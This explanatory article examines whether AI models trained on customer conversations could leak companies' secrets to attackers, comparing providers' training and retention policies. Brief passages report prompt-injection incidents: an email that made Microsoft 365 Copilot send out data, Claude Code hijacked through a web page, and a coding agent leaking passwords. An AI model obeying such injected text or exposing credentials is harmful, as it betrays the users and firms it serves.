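# Could AI models trained on customer interactions help attack those same customers?

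## What would have to happen for a model to help attack its own customers?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting it one piece at a time. Companies use these assistants to write and repair software, and their staff share source code, configuration files and descriptions of how internal systems fit together. Interaction data is everything that passes between a user and such a product, including prompts, files, the model's outputs, the user's edits and clicks on the thumbs-up button. Providers train some of their later models on some of this data. So a model could, in principle, learn a fact about a company's systems from an employee's prompt and reveal it to someone who wants to break into that company.

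A model could in principle help attack its own customers, but several separate things would have to happen, and the attack would fail if any one of them didn't. To see why, it helps to distinguish between what a model retains from its training and what the company running it stores on its disks.

### Learning a fact and storing a file

During training, a model repeatedly guesses the next word in a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which the model has to continue. Its early guesses are largely random. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its answers, and the guesses get better over millions of sentences. Anything the model can state without being given the information at the time comes from these weights. OpenAI lists three sources for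 its training material: the public internet, partner companies, and whatever users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate.

A model's context is the text it works from when it answers a particular request. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes this as a "working memory", different from the training data. For some Claude models, the context can hold up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), enough for a good deal of source code. A model can quote a file in its context line by line. But answering a question about the file doesn't change the model's weights, and another customer's request has its own context.

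David C and Paul J, two technical directors at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *ChatGPT and large language models* that a model does not automatically absorb what people type into it. Many people in March 2023 assumed that a chatbot learned things from one user and passed them on to the next. The two directors were concerned instead that the provider stores the queries, that its staff or contractors may be able to read them, and that it may build them into a later version.

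An employee can open a stored conversation, a thief can copy it, and the provider can delete it. A model's weights contain no such record. Anthropic states that its models do not store text like a database and have no access to the original training data once training is over, and OpenAI likewise says that its models retain no copies. These are fair descriptions of the format, but they don't rule out a model reproducing text it was trained on. OpenAI concedes elsewhere that a model may occasionally repeat widely quoted content. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) goes further and treats it as well established that models memorise portions of their training data and can reproduce them in response to related prompts, larger models more readily than smaller ones. If a model can regenerate a customer's password, the password is exposed even without a stored copy.

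According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, a consumer who switches off training keeps new and previously stored chats out of future training runs. Chats already used for training stay in the models that Anthropic trained on them.

### The chain of conditions

A developer at a fictional payments firm can't get a program to connect to a database, and pastes the whole configuration file into an assistant. The file contains the server's name, which includes an abbreviation of the firm's name, and the server's password. The password is a credential, which means any password, key or token that grants access to a system. In a comment in the file, a colleague noted that the firm's login service doesn't limit wrong guesses and needs a rewrite. The assistant finds a missing quotation mark, and the developer closes the window and forgets about the exchange.

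For an attacker to profit from this file by way of a model's training, all of the following must hold:

1. The data reaches the provider.
2. The provider uses it in training.
3. The model retains it.
4. Somebody outside the firm can get it out.
5. That person can tie it to the firm.
6. It is true, and still useful.

The server name, the password and the comment all reach the provider when the developer presses enter. Coding assistants now also open files by themselves, so the developer doesn't have to paste anything. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an assistant that read entire configuration files over ten sessions and leaked live passwords. According to *Z.ai Disables ZCode Features Over Privacy Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026), the AI company Z.ai switched off parts of its coding tool after reports that the tool had tried to upload code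 repositories from users' machines.

Whether the file is then used for training depends largely on the developer's account. ChatGPT is trained further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, but business contracts commonly exclude such use. A contract of that kind would most likely keep the file out of training, whereas a file shared through a personal account may be included. The provider may also filter its training data, though a filter for personal data would not necessarily remove a server name.

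The model may not retain all three facts equally well. The password is a random string that may occur only once in the training set. From a great many such files, the model will certainly learn that a password belongs on that line, but it may or may not memorise this particular one. It is more likely to retain the server name if the firm's developers paste similar files every week. The comment is ordinary English, so the model could lose the wording but keep the gist. It could also keep only the general observation that some login services don't limit guesses, which is in any security textbook anyway.

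Someone then has to get the fact out of the model through extraction, which means recovering training examples by querying or inspecting the model. A fact can be stored in the weights even if no realistic question would bring it up. Outsiders also haven't seen the file, so they don't know what to ask for. The model may also refuse to answer. OpenAI trains its models to avoid answering requests for private or sensitive information about individuals, but it is unclear whether that training would extend to questions about a payments firm's database server.

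Even if the model outputs the password, the password alone doesn't show which system it opens. It appeared within a line or two of the server name in the file, but the model may not retain the link between them. The server name at least points to the firm, because it includes the firm's abbreviation. The comment about unlimited guesses doesn't identify anyone, and without the rest of the file it could apply to thousands of companies. Target-specific knowledge means non-public facts about one identifiable organisation's systems that a model can state or use. A model could be very good at breaking into computers in general without having any of this knowledge.

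Models also make things up, as David C and Paul J warned, and an attacker can't tell an invented password from a real one without trying it. Even a real password may not work. Months can pass between a conversation and the release of a model trained on it, and the firm may have changed the password in the meantime, or the server may accept connections only from inside the firm's network. The comment might well stay useful longest, because rewriting a login service can take a year, while changing a password takes minutes. A scanner for leaked passwords would miss the comment.

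All six conditions have to hold, so the chance that they do is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. To use invented numbers, if each condition held half the time, all six would hold in one case in 64. If two of them held only one time in a hundred and the other four still held half the time, the figure would drop to one in 160,000. The real values will differ from fact to fact and from provider to provider. A small product means a low risk for one firm with one file. But if a provider has many millions of users, something very unlikely for each file may still happen to one of them, which is enough for an attacker who doesn't care whom they rob.

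If any of these steps fails, customer data can still leak by other routes. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sort privacy incidents partly by the role the model plays in them. When training data resurfaces in an output, the model has acted as a data store. When conversations leak through a breach at the provider, the model is "not directly involved". A breach could expose the payments firm's server name, password and comment even if no model had learned them.

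This second danger has been observed in practice. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment in which a team at the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing planted secrets and watched for anyone using them. The secrets included cloud keys, server names, web addresses and passwords (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*), much like the payments firm's file. The team found break-ins at three providers. Attackers first tried to log in with some of the stolen cloud keys within hours (McDaniel, 2026, *Dragos Canary Study*). They could read a password directly from the request, whereas a password leaked through training would have to survive months of processing and then be drawn out by a lucky question.

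### Where the worry began

Soon after ChatGPT came out in late November 2022, Amazon employees were asking on an internal Slack channel whether they could use it for work. A senior company lawyer told them not to give it anything confidential, including code they were working on. According to Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* (January 2023), she wrote that what staff typed in might become training data for a later version, and that she had "already seen instances where its output closely matches existing material".

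That remark is far from proof that Amazon's secrets had gone into ChatGPT and come out again. The article includes no example of the matching output and no explanation of the resemblance, and Amazon's spokesperson did not respond to questions. The timing makes employees' prompts a less likely cause, because a model learns from its users' prompts only when the developer trains it again, and ChatGPT was at most two months old. A match might also come from Amazon's public documentation, or from code that any competent programmer would write in much the same way. Another employee in the channel was "both scared and excited" that ChatGPT correctly solved several of Amazon's interview questions for a coding job, but ChatGPT may simply have been good at interview questions.

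In the same article, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, expected companies to wonder whether, after some months of widespread use, people could extract private corporate information from the model with clever prompts. OpenAI said that it removed personally identifiable information from its data, but Bender pointed out that this category probably did not include a corporation's intellectual property.

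There is good reason to believe that Samsung's material reached OpenAI, but no evidence that it ever came back out. Samsung's semiconductor division began to allow ChatGPT on 11 March 2023. Less than three weeks later Jeong (2023), in *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, reported three incidents. One employee, looking for the cause of an error, had pasted in the source code of a program that downloads data from a measurement database. Another had pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and asked for a faster version. A third had transcribed a phone recording of a meeting and asked for minutes. Samsung told its staff that it could not retrieve content from an outside server, and it capped each question at 1,024 bytes, perhaps twenty or thirty lines of code.

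Jeong wrote as though submitting the code had made it training data. That was a reasonable assumption, because OpenAI could then train on what people submitted to ChatGPT, as Gordon (2023) explained in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*. But none of these reports shows that OpenAI did train on Samsung's code, or that another user ever saw any of it. At the start of May, Samsung banned staff from using such tools, and later described the ban as temporary. The memo announcing it, which Bloomberg obtained and The Japan Times (2023) carried, gave as one reason that data on external servers "could end up being disclosed to other users". The code met the first condition in the chain, but the later steps remained fears about what might happen.

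Samsung and Amazon mostly feared losing trade secrets. Samsung's measurement and yield programs would interest a rival chipmaker, and Amazon's lawyer was worried about output that resembled confidential material. In an internal Samsung survey, 65% of respondents called AI services a security risk, but the coverage of the two companies does not describe an intruder using ChatGPT's answers to get into their systems. The distinction affects how long a leak does harm. A company cannot take back a manufacturing method once a competitor has read it, but it can replace a password the same afternoon if it knows the password has leaked.

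Large customers still worry mainly about trade secrets. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* described companies limiting which models their employees may use, and for which tasks, because they feared providers would train on their intellectual property. OpenAI and Anthropic both responded that they do not train on enterprise customers' data by default.

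## Which customer data do AI companies train on?

OpenAI and Anthropic answered those worried companies accurately, but only about business accounts. OpenAI, Google and the code-hosting site GitHub train on what people with individual accounts type unless they switch training off, while Anthropic asks each of them to choose. All four companies generally keep business customers' data out of training unless the customer agrees. At Anthropic, though, one click on the thumbs-down button by a customer's employee may be enough to agree to training on that conversation.

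Some AI companies treat individual subscribers like free users rather than business customers. OpenAI can train on data from ChatGPT Pro subscribers by default, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* applies the same default to Copilot Pro+, a paid plan for its coding assistant. Google instead distinguished between paying and non-paying developers who used its Gemini models through an API, which lets developers' own programs send requests. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allowed it to use prompts for training only if the developer paid nothing. Non-paying developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK also got the paid terms. Google later counted all of a developer's use as paid once the developer had activated a billing account.

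For the chat assistants, the rules are in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Put side by side, the main terms look like this:

| Account | What may go into training | Default | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Conversations and coding tasks | On | Temporary chats stay out. Rated conversations and some security sessions may go in despite an opt-out. |
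| OpenAI: ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu; API | Nothing | Off | API customers can opt in. |
| Anthropic: Claude Free, Pro, Max, including Claude Code | Chats and coding sessions | The user chooses | Incognito chats stay out. Rated and flagged conversations may go in despite a refusal. |
| Anthropic: Claude for Work, API | Nothing | Off | Rated conversations and bug reports may go in. Organisations can opt in. |
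| GitHub: Copilot Free, Pro, Pro+ | Prompts, outputs, code snippets and their context | On | Stored private code stays out. |
| GitHub: Copilot Business, Enterprise | Nothing | Off | GitHub names none. |
| Google: Gemini app, personal account | Chats and shared files | On for adults (as of 2025) | Temporary chats stay out. Feedback brings in recent chats despite an opt-out. |
| Google: Antigravity coding tool, personal account | Interactions with the tool | On | Users can change a setting. |
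| Google: Gemini in Workspace | Nothing outside the customer's own domain | Off | The customer can give permission. |
| Google: Gemini API, unpaid (2024 terms) | Prompts, files and responses | On | European users get the paid terms. |
| Google: Gemini API, paid (2024 terms) | Nothing | Off | Google keeps usage details such as token counts under separate terms. |

### What individuals agree to

Anthropic used to treat individuals' data much as it treats businesses' data. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic trained on neither by default, except when someone rated an answer. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced new consumer terms on 28 August. Existing users had until 8 October to choose whether Anthropic could train on their chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

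The new terms also apply to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, when someone uses it with a Free, Pro or Max account. This is probably the most important part of the terms for a company's source code, because a coding session can take in far more of a program than anyone would paste into a chat window. The terms do not apply to Claude for Work, the government and education versions, or the API, including when a customer uses it through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

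If users allow training, Anthropic stores their data for five years instead of 30 days. The terms cover only new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Conversations that users delete are not used in future training. Anthropic revised its privacy policy again in July 2026 but left users in control of the training setting, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

Even if a user refuses to let Anthropic train on their conversations, the company may use those it flags for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces the rules on misuse. Those models presumably sort conversations and don't chat with the public, so an outsider would have a hard time asking them about a company's servers. But a misuse filter might well flag a conversation in which an engineer asks how to break into their employer's login service in order to fix it.

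When a user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It first removes the link to the user's ID, such as an email address. This protects the user's identity but does not remove a server name mentioned in the conversation. Anthropic also filters or obscures sensitive data in the chats that users have allowed it to train on, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* It does not publish how often the filter misses something.

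Connectors let Claude read from services such as Google Drive. Anthropic excludes raw connector content from training unless the user copies it into the conversation. But if Claude reads a confidential design document through a connector and describes it in its answer, the description is part of the conversation. Anthropic includes the "entire related conversation" in the data it may use, so on a plain reading, it may train on the description even though it excludes the document itself.

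GitHub went further than Anthropic by turning training on automatically. Since 24 April 2026 it has trained its models on interaction data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless users opt out or had already switched off data collection for product improvement. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, its parent company, which must respect the same opt-outs. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* reports that GitHub won't give the data to outside model developers for their own training, although it may hire service providers to help with GitHub's.

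Developers are most likely to misunderstand the rules for private repositories, which hold a project's code and history and are open only to people the owner has let in. GitHub promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the copies stored on its servers. But Copilot needs to see the surrounding code to suggest the next line, so it sends some of that code to a model while the developer works. GitHub counts those snippets as interaction data and may train on them. ITPro quotes Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, as saying the company chose the phrase "at rest" deliberately for this reason. Someone who spends a year working through a private codebase with Copilot could send GitHub a good part of it in snippets, without GitHub ever touching the stored copy.

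Rodriguez has also explained why the company wants the data. Tests with data from Microsoft employees had already led developers to accept more of Copilot's suggestions, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. So models seem to learn something useful from interaction data. This may only be general habits, such as how programmers like to name things, and a higher acceptance rate is not evidence that the model has retained anyone's secrets.

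OpenAI splits its training opt-out across several settings. Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" keeps new ChatGPT conversations out of training. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, has a separate setting for whether OpenAI may train on additional context from the environments Codex works in, and OpenAI warns that changing the ChatGPT setting does not affect it. A developer who turns off only the ChatGPT setting could reasonably believe they had opted out of everything.

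One of OpenAI's exceptions applies to individuals in its Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak Blue, which support more sensitive work. When they use Daybreak on a personal account, OpenAI may use the content to improve its models even if they have turned training off. The stated purpose is to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse, which is a sensible aim. But if people use these sessions to look for weaknesses in real systems, the conversations could contain information that would help an intruder.

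When a setting called Keep Activity is on in the Gemini app, Google trains on the saved chats and has human reviewers read some of them. Google asks people not to enter anything confidential while the setting is on. The setting was on by default for adults in March 2025, when it had a different name. Turning it off keeps future chats out of training unless the user sends feedback. Google collects up to 24 hours of earlier chats with the feedback, including uploaded files and material from connected apps, so an employee who complains about one bad answer may also send Google a whole day's work. Whether the setting is on or off, Google can anonymise chats and use the resulting data to improve its services.

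### The payments firm and the personal account

Suppose the payments firm has bought ChatGPT Enterprise and Copilot Business at its lawyers' request, and neither OpenAI nor GitHub trains on what its staff do there. The developer with the broken database connection then sends the configuration file from a laptop that is still signed in to a personal account.

OpenAI's promise in the firm's contract applies only to the firm's workspace, and the developer accepted different terms when signing up as an individual. With ChatGPT Plus or Copilot Free, the file may be used for training unless the developer has turned that setting off. With Claude Pro, it depends on the choice the developer made in a pop-up window, possibly more than a year ago.

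GitHub uses filters to remove sensitive data. These would most likely catch the password but could well miss the server name and the colleague's comment. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* lists comments, documentation, file names, repository structure and the code near the cursor among the data GitHub may collect.

If the developer notices the mistake the next morning, the remedies are partial. OpenAI applies an opt-out to new conversations, and GitHub stops collecting from the moment of the opt-out. Deleting the chat would keep it out of future training at Anthropic. The firm can change the password if the developer reports the mistake. Otherwise it may never learn about the file, since its administrators don't manage personal accounts. Employers also struggle to count such cases for this reason.

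Carelessness doesn't explain all of this. In *Data privacy for commercial use*, a post on Google's developer forum, j1251 wanted to use Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to write software for sale. The terms exempted people who signed in through a business subscription, but j1251 reported that the tool did not yet accept business sign-ins and that the available plans required a personal Gmail address. In June 2026, Google shut off the individual tiers of an older coding assistant and directed their users to Antigravity, according to its announcement *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Business subscribers to the older product kept their access.

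Washington State University requires staff to use Copilot through university-managed licences when they work on code that the university owns or sponsors. They may use a personal plan with that code only if they have switched off training and obtained written approval beforehand. WSU also encourages people to check which plan they are on. This check is useful because Copilot appears in the same editor whoever pays for it. The rule gives the university grounds to object if someone breaks it, but it doesn't prevent staff from sending code to Copilot through a personal plan.

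### What business contracts still allow

Business terms nearly always contain the words "by default", and a customer can change the default. Anthropic runs a Development Partner Program for organisations that want to share their Claude Code sessions for training. When an administrator with the authority to sign agreements clicks "Join", the choice applies to every member of the organisation. Anthropic says in *About the Development Partner Program* that it informs the members, and that it keeps the data for up to two years even if the organisation leaves. Customers cannot join if they have zero data retention, which is a promise that the provider won't keep prompts and outputs after processing a request.

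OpenAI gives some organisations free use of its models in return for the same kind of permission. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, the owner of an API account can choose to share the organisation's traffic. Organisations that qualify for free use get up to a million tokens a day on the larger models and ten million on the smaller ones, or a quarter of that if they are in the lower usage tiers. OpenAI asks customers not to share anything sensitive, confidential or proprietary, and to confirm that they have permission to share what they do. Enterprise customers cannot share their traffic this way.

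The offer could affect the payments firm even if the firm itself would never accept it. If the firm buys a help-desk tool that a small software company built on OpenAI's API, and that company accepts the free tokens, the firm's support tickets could go to OpenAI for training without anyone at the firm agreeing to it. The software company would break OpenAI's conditions if it shared the tickets without permission. Whether it has permission depends on its contract with the firm, and such contracts are often vague.

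Many software contracts let the supplier use customer data to "improve", "build" or "enhance" its products. Lawyers who wrote these vague clauses before generative AI were likely thinking of bug fixes. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) warns that the same wording can now cover training a model that serves other customers, unless the customer has negotiated a limit. According to data it cites from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, 92% of AI contracts claim rights over customer data beyond what the service needs, compared with a market average of 63%. The 92% includes every kind of extra use, such as competitive research, and suppliers may not use every right they claim, so it isn't the share of suppliers that train on customer data.

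Some suppliers say openly that they train on customer data. The software company IPsoft (2024) reserved the right to train its AI features on customers' inputs and outputs after removing anything that identified the customer or any person and combining the rest with other data. A careful clean-up of the payments firm's file would remove the server name and should remove the password, but the comment about the login service could remain unchanged. It is difficult to tell whether text without names still reveals how a particular firm works. Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* describes how the company uses anonymised or aggregated interactions, such as whether people accept a spelling correction, to improve spell check and spam filters. It's hard to see how an attacker could use that data.

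Feedback is the exception that an ordinary employee can trigger alone. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic may train on conversations that a user rates or reports as a bug, and it stores a rated conversation for up to five years. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can remove the rating buttons for the whole organisation, which takes a minute and seems well worth doing. Google uses feedback on Workspace, its office suite, to fix bugs and track satisfaction, but not to train the generative models behind it.

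### What a customer can check

A customer can read the contract, check which plan each account is on and look at the settings, but can't see what went into a training run. Even the settings can be confusing. On another Google forum, msamo, in *Clarification on Training Restriction Clause in GCP Terms*, quoted Google Cloud's promise not to train on customer data without permission, and asked how to find out whether they had given it. In the Antigravity discussion, a Google representative said that switching off "Enable telemetry" stops the collection of interactions data. Several developers then asked whether that included their prompts and code, and one requested a clear yes or no, but the thread shows no answer from Google. The developers were right that they had no way to check, though Google's silence doesn't prove one participant's conclusion that it must be training on everything.

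OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists the public internet, partners and the company's own researchers as sources of training data, but omits individual users' conversations, which OpenAI names as a source elsewhere. A manager who read only the business page might not realise that an employee's personal account works differently.

Providers also often point to audits. OpenAI lists SOC 2 Type 2 among the standards it aligns with, and Google lists SOC 2 among its many certifications for Gemini. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accounting firm reviews a company's controls, which are its procedures for things like limiting who can open customer data. For a Type 2 report, the firm also tests whether those controls worked over a period, usually several months. These audits are useful because a company that loses track of who can read its customers' files will probably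 also lose track of which files it promised not to train on.

But the auditor tests the controls that the company has described. If one of them keeps business conversations out of the training data, the auditor can look for evidence that it worked. A clean report is little evidence of how the company handles training if the description leaves training out. A SOC 2 auditor does not normally test the finished model for information about a customer. A customer who wants more assurance than the SOC 2 logo gives should ask for the full report and check whether it covers training.

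An audit may also leave out some versions of a product. Google's promise not to train on Workspace customers' data covers Gemini in Chrome, the version built into its browser, but Google says this version does not yet support SOC or ISO compliance. ISO/IEC 42001, another standard on Google's list, concerns how a company manages its AI systems, so it too is mainly evidence about procedures.

If a provider trains on customer data after promising not to, the customer can sue for breach of contract, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act under the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. According to PYMNTS, the FTC also warned in February 2024 that a business that collected data under one set of privacy commitments cannot unilaterally rewrite them to allow AI training, and that doing so quietly may be unfair or deceptive. Anthropic and GitHub seem to have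 avoided this. They announced their new terms publicly before the changes took full effect, and applied them to new data and, in Anthropic's case, to old chats that users chose to resume.

European data protection law gives individuals more rights, but it helps the payments firm less. In the European Economic Area and the UK, GitHub justifies training as a "legitimate interest", so it does not ask for consent first, but individuals have a right to object. That right covers only personal data. A database password or a remark about a login service is usually not information about a person, so the firm would have to rely on its contracts, none of which covers the developer's personal account.

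The FTC has occasionally gone beyond fines and warnings. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the company behind a photo-storage app, to delete models built from users' photos, after accusing it of misleading people about face recognition and the deletion of their pictures. Large models are expensive to train, so an AI company would have a strong reason to avoid such an order. But the FTC would first have to find out about the breach, and the customers whose data was involved would struggle to notice it.

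## What happens to customer data that is stored but not trained on?

A business contract can bar the provider from training on the payments firm's configuration file but still let it store a copy. No model learns the file that way, but a thief could copy it, a court could order the provider to hand it over, or a software fault could expose it to another customer.

Someone who steals the stored copy doesn't need a model to have been trained on the file and to have memorised it, which are the hardest conditions to meet. The file still has to reach the provider, and the password still has to work. The thief gets the file exactly as the developer sent it, with the server name next to the password, but needs a way into the provider's systems, which the attackers in the Dragos experiment had.

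### Faults, court orders and caches

On 20 March 2023, nine days after Samsung's chip division began to allow ChatGPT, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of strangers' conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that the website used to fetch data from a cache, a temporary data store. If someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the response could go to another user. Some users may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation, which can reveal far more than a title because it can contain an entire configuration file. OpenAI also found that the bug might have exposed payment details, including the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. The language model played no part in this, and the same bug could have affected an online shop.

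Courts can also override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered Free, Plus and Pro accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. For several months, covered users who deleted a chat containing a password could not count on OpenAI to erase it.

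Early in 2025, the security company Lasso found that Microsoft Copilot, a chat assistant that shares its name with GitHub's coding tool, could return the contents of GitHub repositories that their owners had made private or deleted. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had cached the repositories while they were public, even if only briefly. The resulting leak looked very much like a model repeating its training data. Lasso counted more than 20,000 such repositories belonging to more than 16,000 organisations, and found over 300 exposed credentials in them.

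Copilot read the cached pages into its context when someone asked a question, so it didn't need to have learned the code in training. The code's owner would find it hard to tell this from a leak of training data, because either way a stranger asks an assistant a question and gets private code back. The cache leak is much easier to fix, because Microsoft can delete the cached page, whereas a developer can't simply delete a file from a model's weights.

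Text can leak from an assistant's context even if the provider stores nothing afterwards. In June 2025 Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. A stranger's email could make Copilot send out data from its context without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. Coding assistants can be vulnerable in a similar way. *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (Stan, 2026) mentions a researcher who hijacked Claude Code just by asking it to summarise a web page. Zero data retention would not have prevented either problem, because it only limits what the provider keeps after the assistant has answered.

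### The dispute over 30 days of logs

Zero data retention protects against theft from the provider's storage, but providers still keep some data under it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for review because the law requires it to report them. Anthropic's version allows storage where the law requires it or where the company needs it to combat misuse. Anthropic also keeps the results from its safety classifiers, which are programs that check conversations for harmful content.

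On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, so all prompts and outputs from these models were kept for 30 days. This changed nothing for most customers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Organisations that had zero data retention could keep it only for older models. If they used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, the stored text stayed with Amazon or Google.

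Anthropic's reason for retaining data was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists espionage campaigns, extortion, and attempts to get past a model's refusals by sending hundreds of slightly different versions of one request. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave a simpler example, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. An honest engineer might ask either question, so a system that keeps no record of the first conversation has little basis for suspecting an attack when it processes the second.

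The logs could also protect the customers whose data they contain. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from its business customers. If a thief used the payments firm's account to plan break-ins, a month of logs might show a sudden, large change in how the account was used.

By default, Anthropic's staff could not open the logs. A small group of approved reviewers could do so in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof audit log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it. These limits protect well against a curious employee but would protect less against a court order or a capable intruder.

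Many customers were not satisfied. Some told Anthropic that they have to notify their own customers and update contracts whenever another company starts to hold their data. Others have strict rules about who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety, and those rules would exclude Anthropic's reviewers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data breaks privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That claim is too broad, because the regulation covers only personal data and often permits storage. But a bank that has promised its clients that no outside company will keep their records can't use such a model for those records, even if the regulation permits it.

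Anthropic had expected this, writing in an August risk report that the rule would probably be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt it. OpenAI didn't, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays on the customer's own servers. OpenAI was also developing an option in which it would store the text, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. If the system finds something suspicious, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin a wider rollout in September.

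The two companies agreed that a safety system has to look at more than one request at a time, but disagreed about who should hold the text. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information. He thought OpenAI's design was feasible but that its results would be hard to verify. OpenAI would have an alert without the conversation that triggered it, and the customer would have to investigate.

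Anthropic moved towards the same arrangement on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers and consulted the chief security officers of the largest American banks. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and warn the customer if they find any. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer pays the cloud provider for storage. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention.

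The rollout to the first customers began on 23 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Two days later, Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) described it as a public beta for eligible organisations that use Claude directly or through Amazon's or Google's cloud, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come. The warnings contain no prompts or outputs, staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers can't read the conversations, and Anthropic does not use them to train models or classifiers. The 30-day rule still applied to organisations that hadn't been offered an alternative, and Anthropic had extended it to Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

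The new system would move the payments firm's stored password from Anthropic's storage to the firm's own. This is probably an improvement, because a break-in at Anthropic would no longer expose a month of the firm's prompts, and a thief who wanted the prompts of a hundred firms would have to break into a hundred accounts. But an intruder already inside the firm's cloud account might find all the passwords its developers had pasted into Claude that month in one place. The firm also needs people to deal with the warnings, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out to security teams in September. A large bank has such people on duty all night, but a payments firm with forty employees may not.

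### Why Nvidia and Palantir held back

Some large companies remained wary after the September announcement. On 14 September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that big firms had demanded new guarantees or cut back their use of AI models because they feared for their intellectual property.

Reuters reported in *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) that the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. 黃 (2026) reported in *輝達對Anthropic踩煞車！限制Claude碰敏感業務 Palantir、國防巨頭也出手* that Nvidia allowed Claude Fable for less sensitive work, such as open-source software, but used its own Nemotron models for important internal tasks, such as monitoring its supply chain. Few other companies have their own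 model to use instead. The data analysis company Palantir wanted an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before it would offer Anthropic's models through its software.

Palantir may have insisted on the word "irrevocable" because Anthropic can change or withdraw the temporary arrangement, as *Covered Models* states. Both AI companies answered the wider fears by pointing to their default terms for business customers, and Anthropic has said it has never trained on these customers' data without explicit permission and never will. These reports contain no evidence that either company broke its promise. Reuters mentioned claims that OpenAI may have trained on user data to help solve a mathematics problem, but gave no evidence for them.

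The customers had a reason to connect storage with training. A provider that keeps prompts for a month could train on them if it broke its promise, or if a new owner or contract changed the rules. Zero data retention protects customers from unwanted training as well as theft, as long as the provider really deletes the data.

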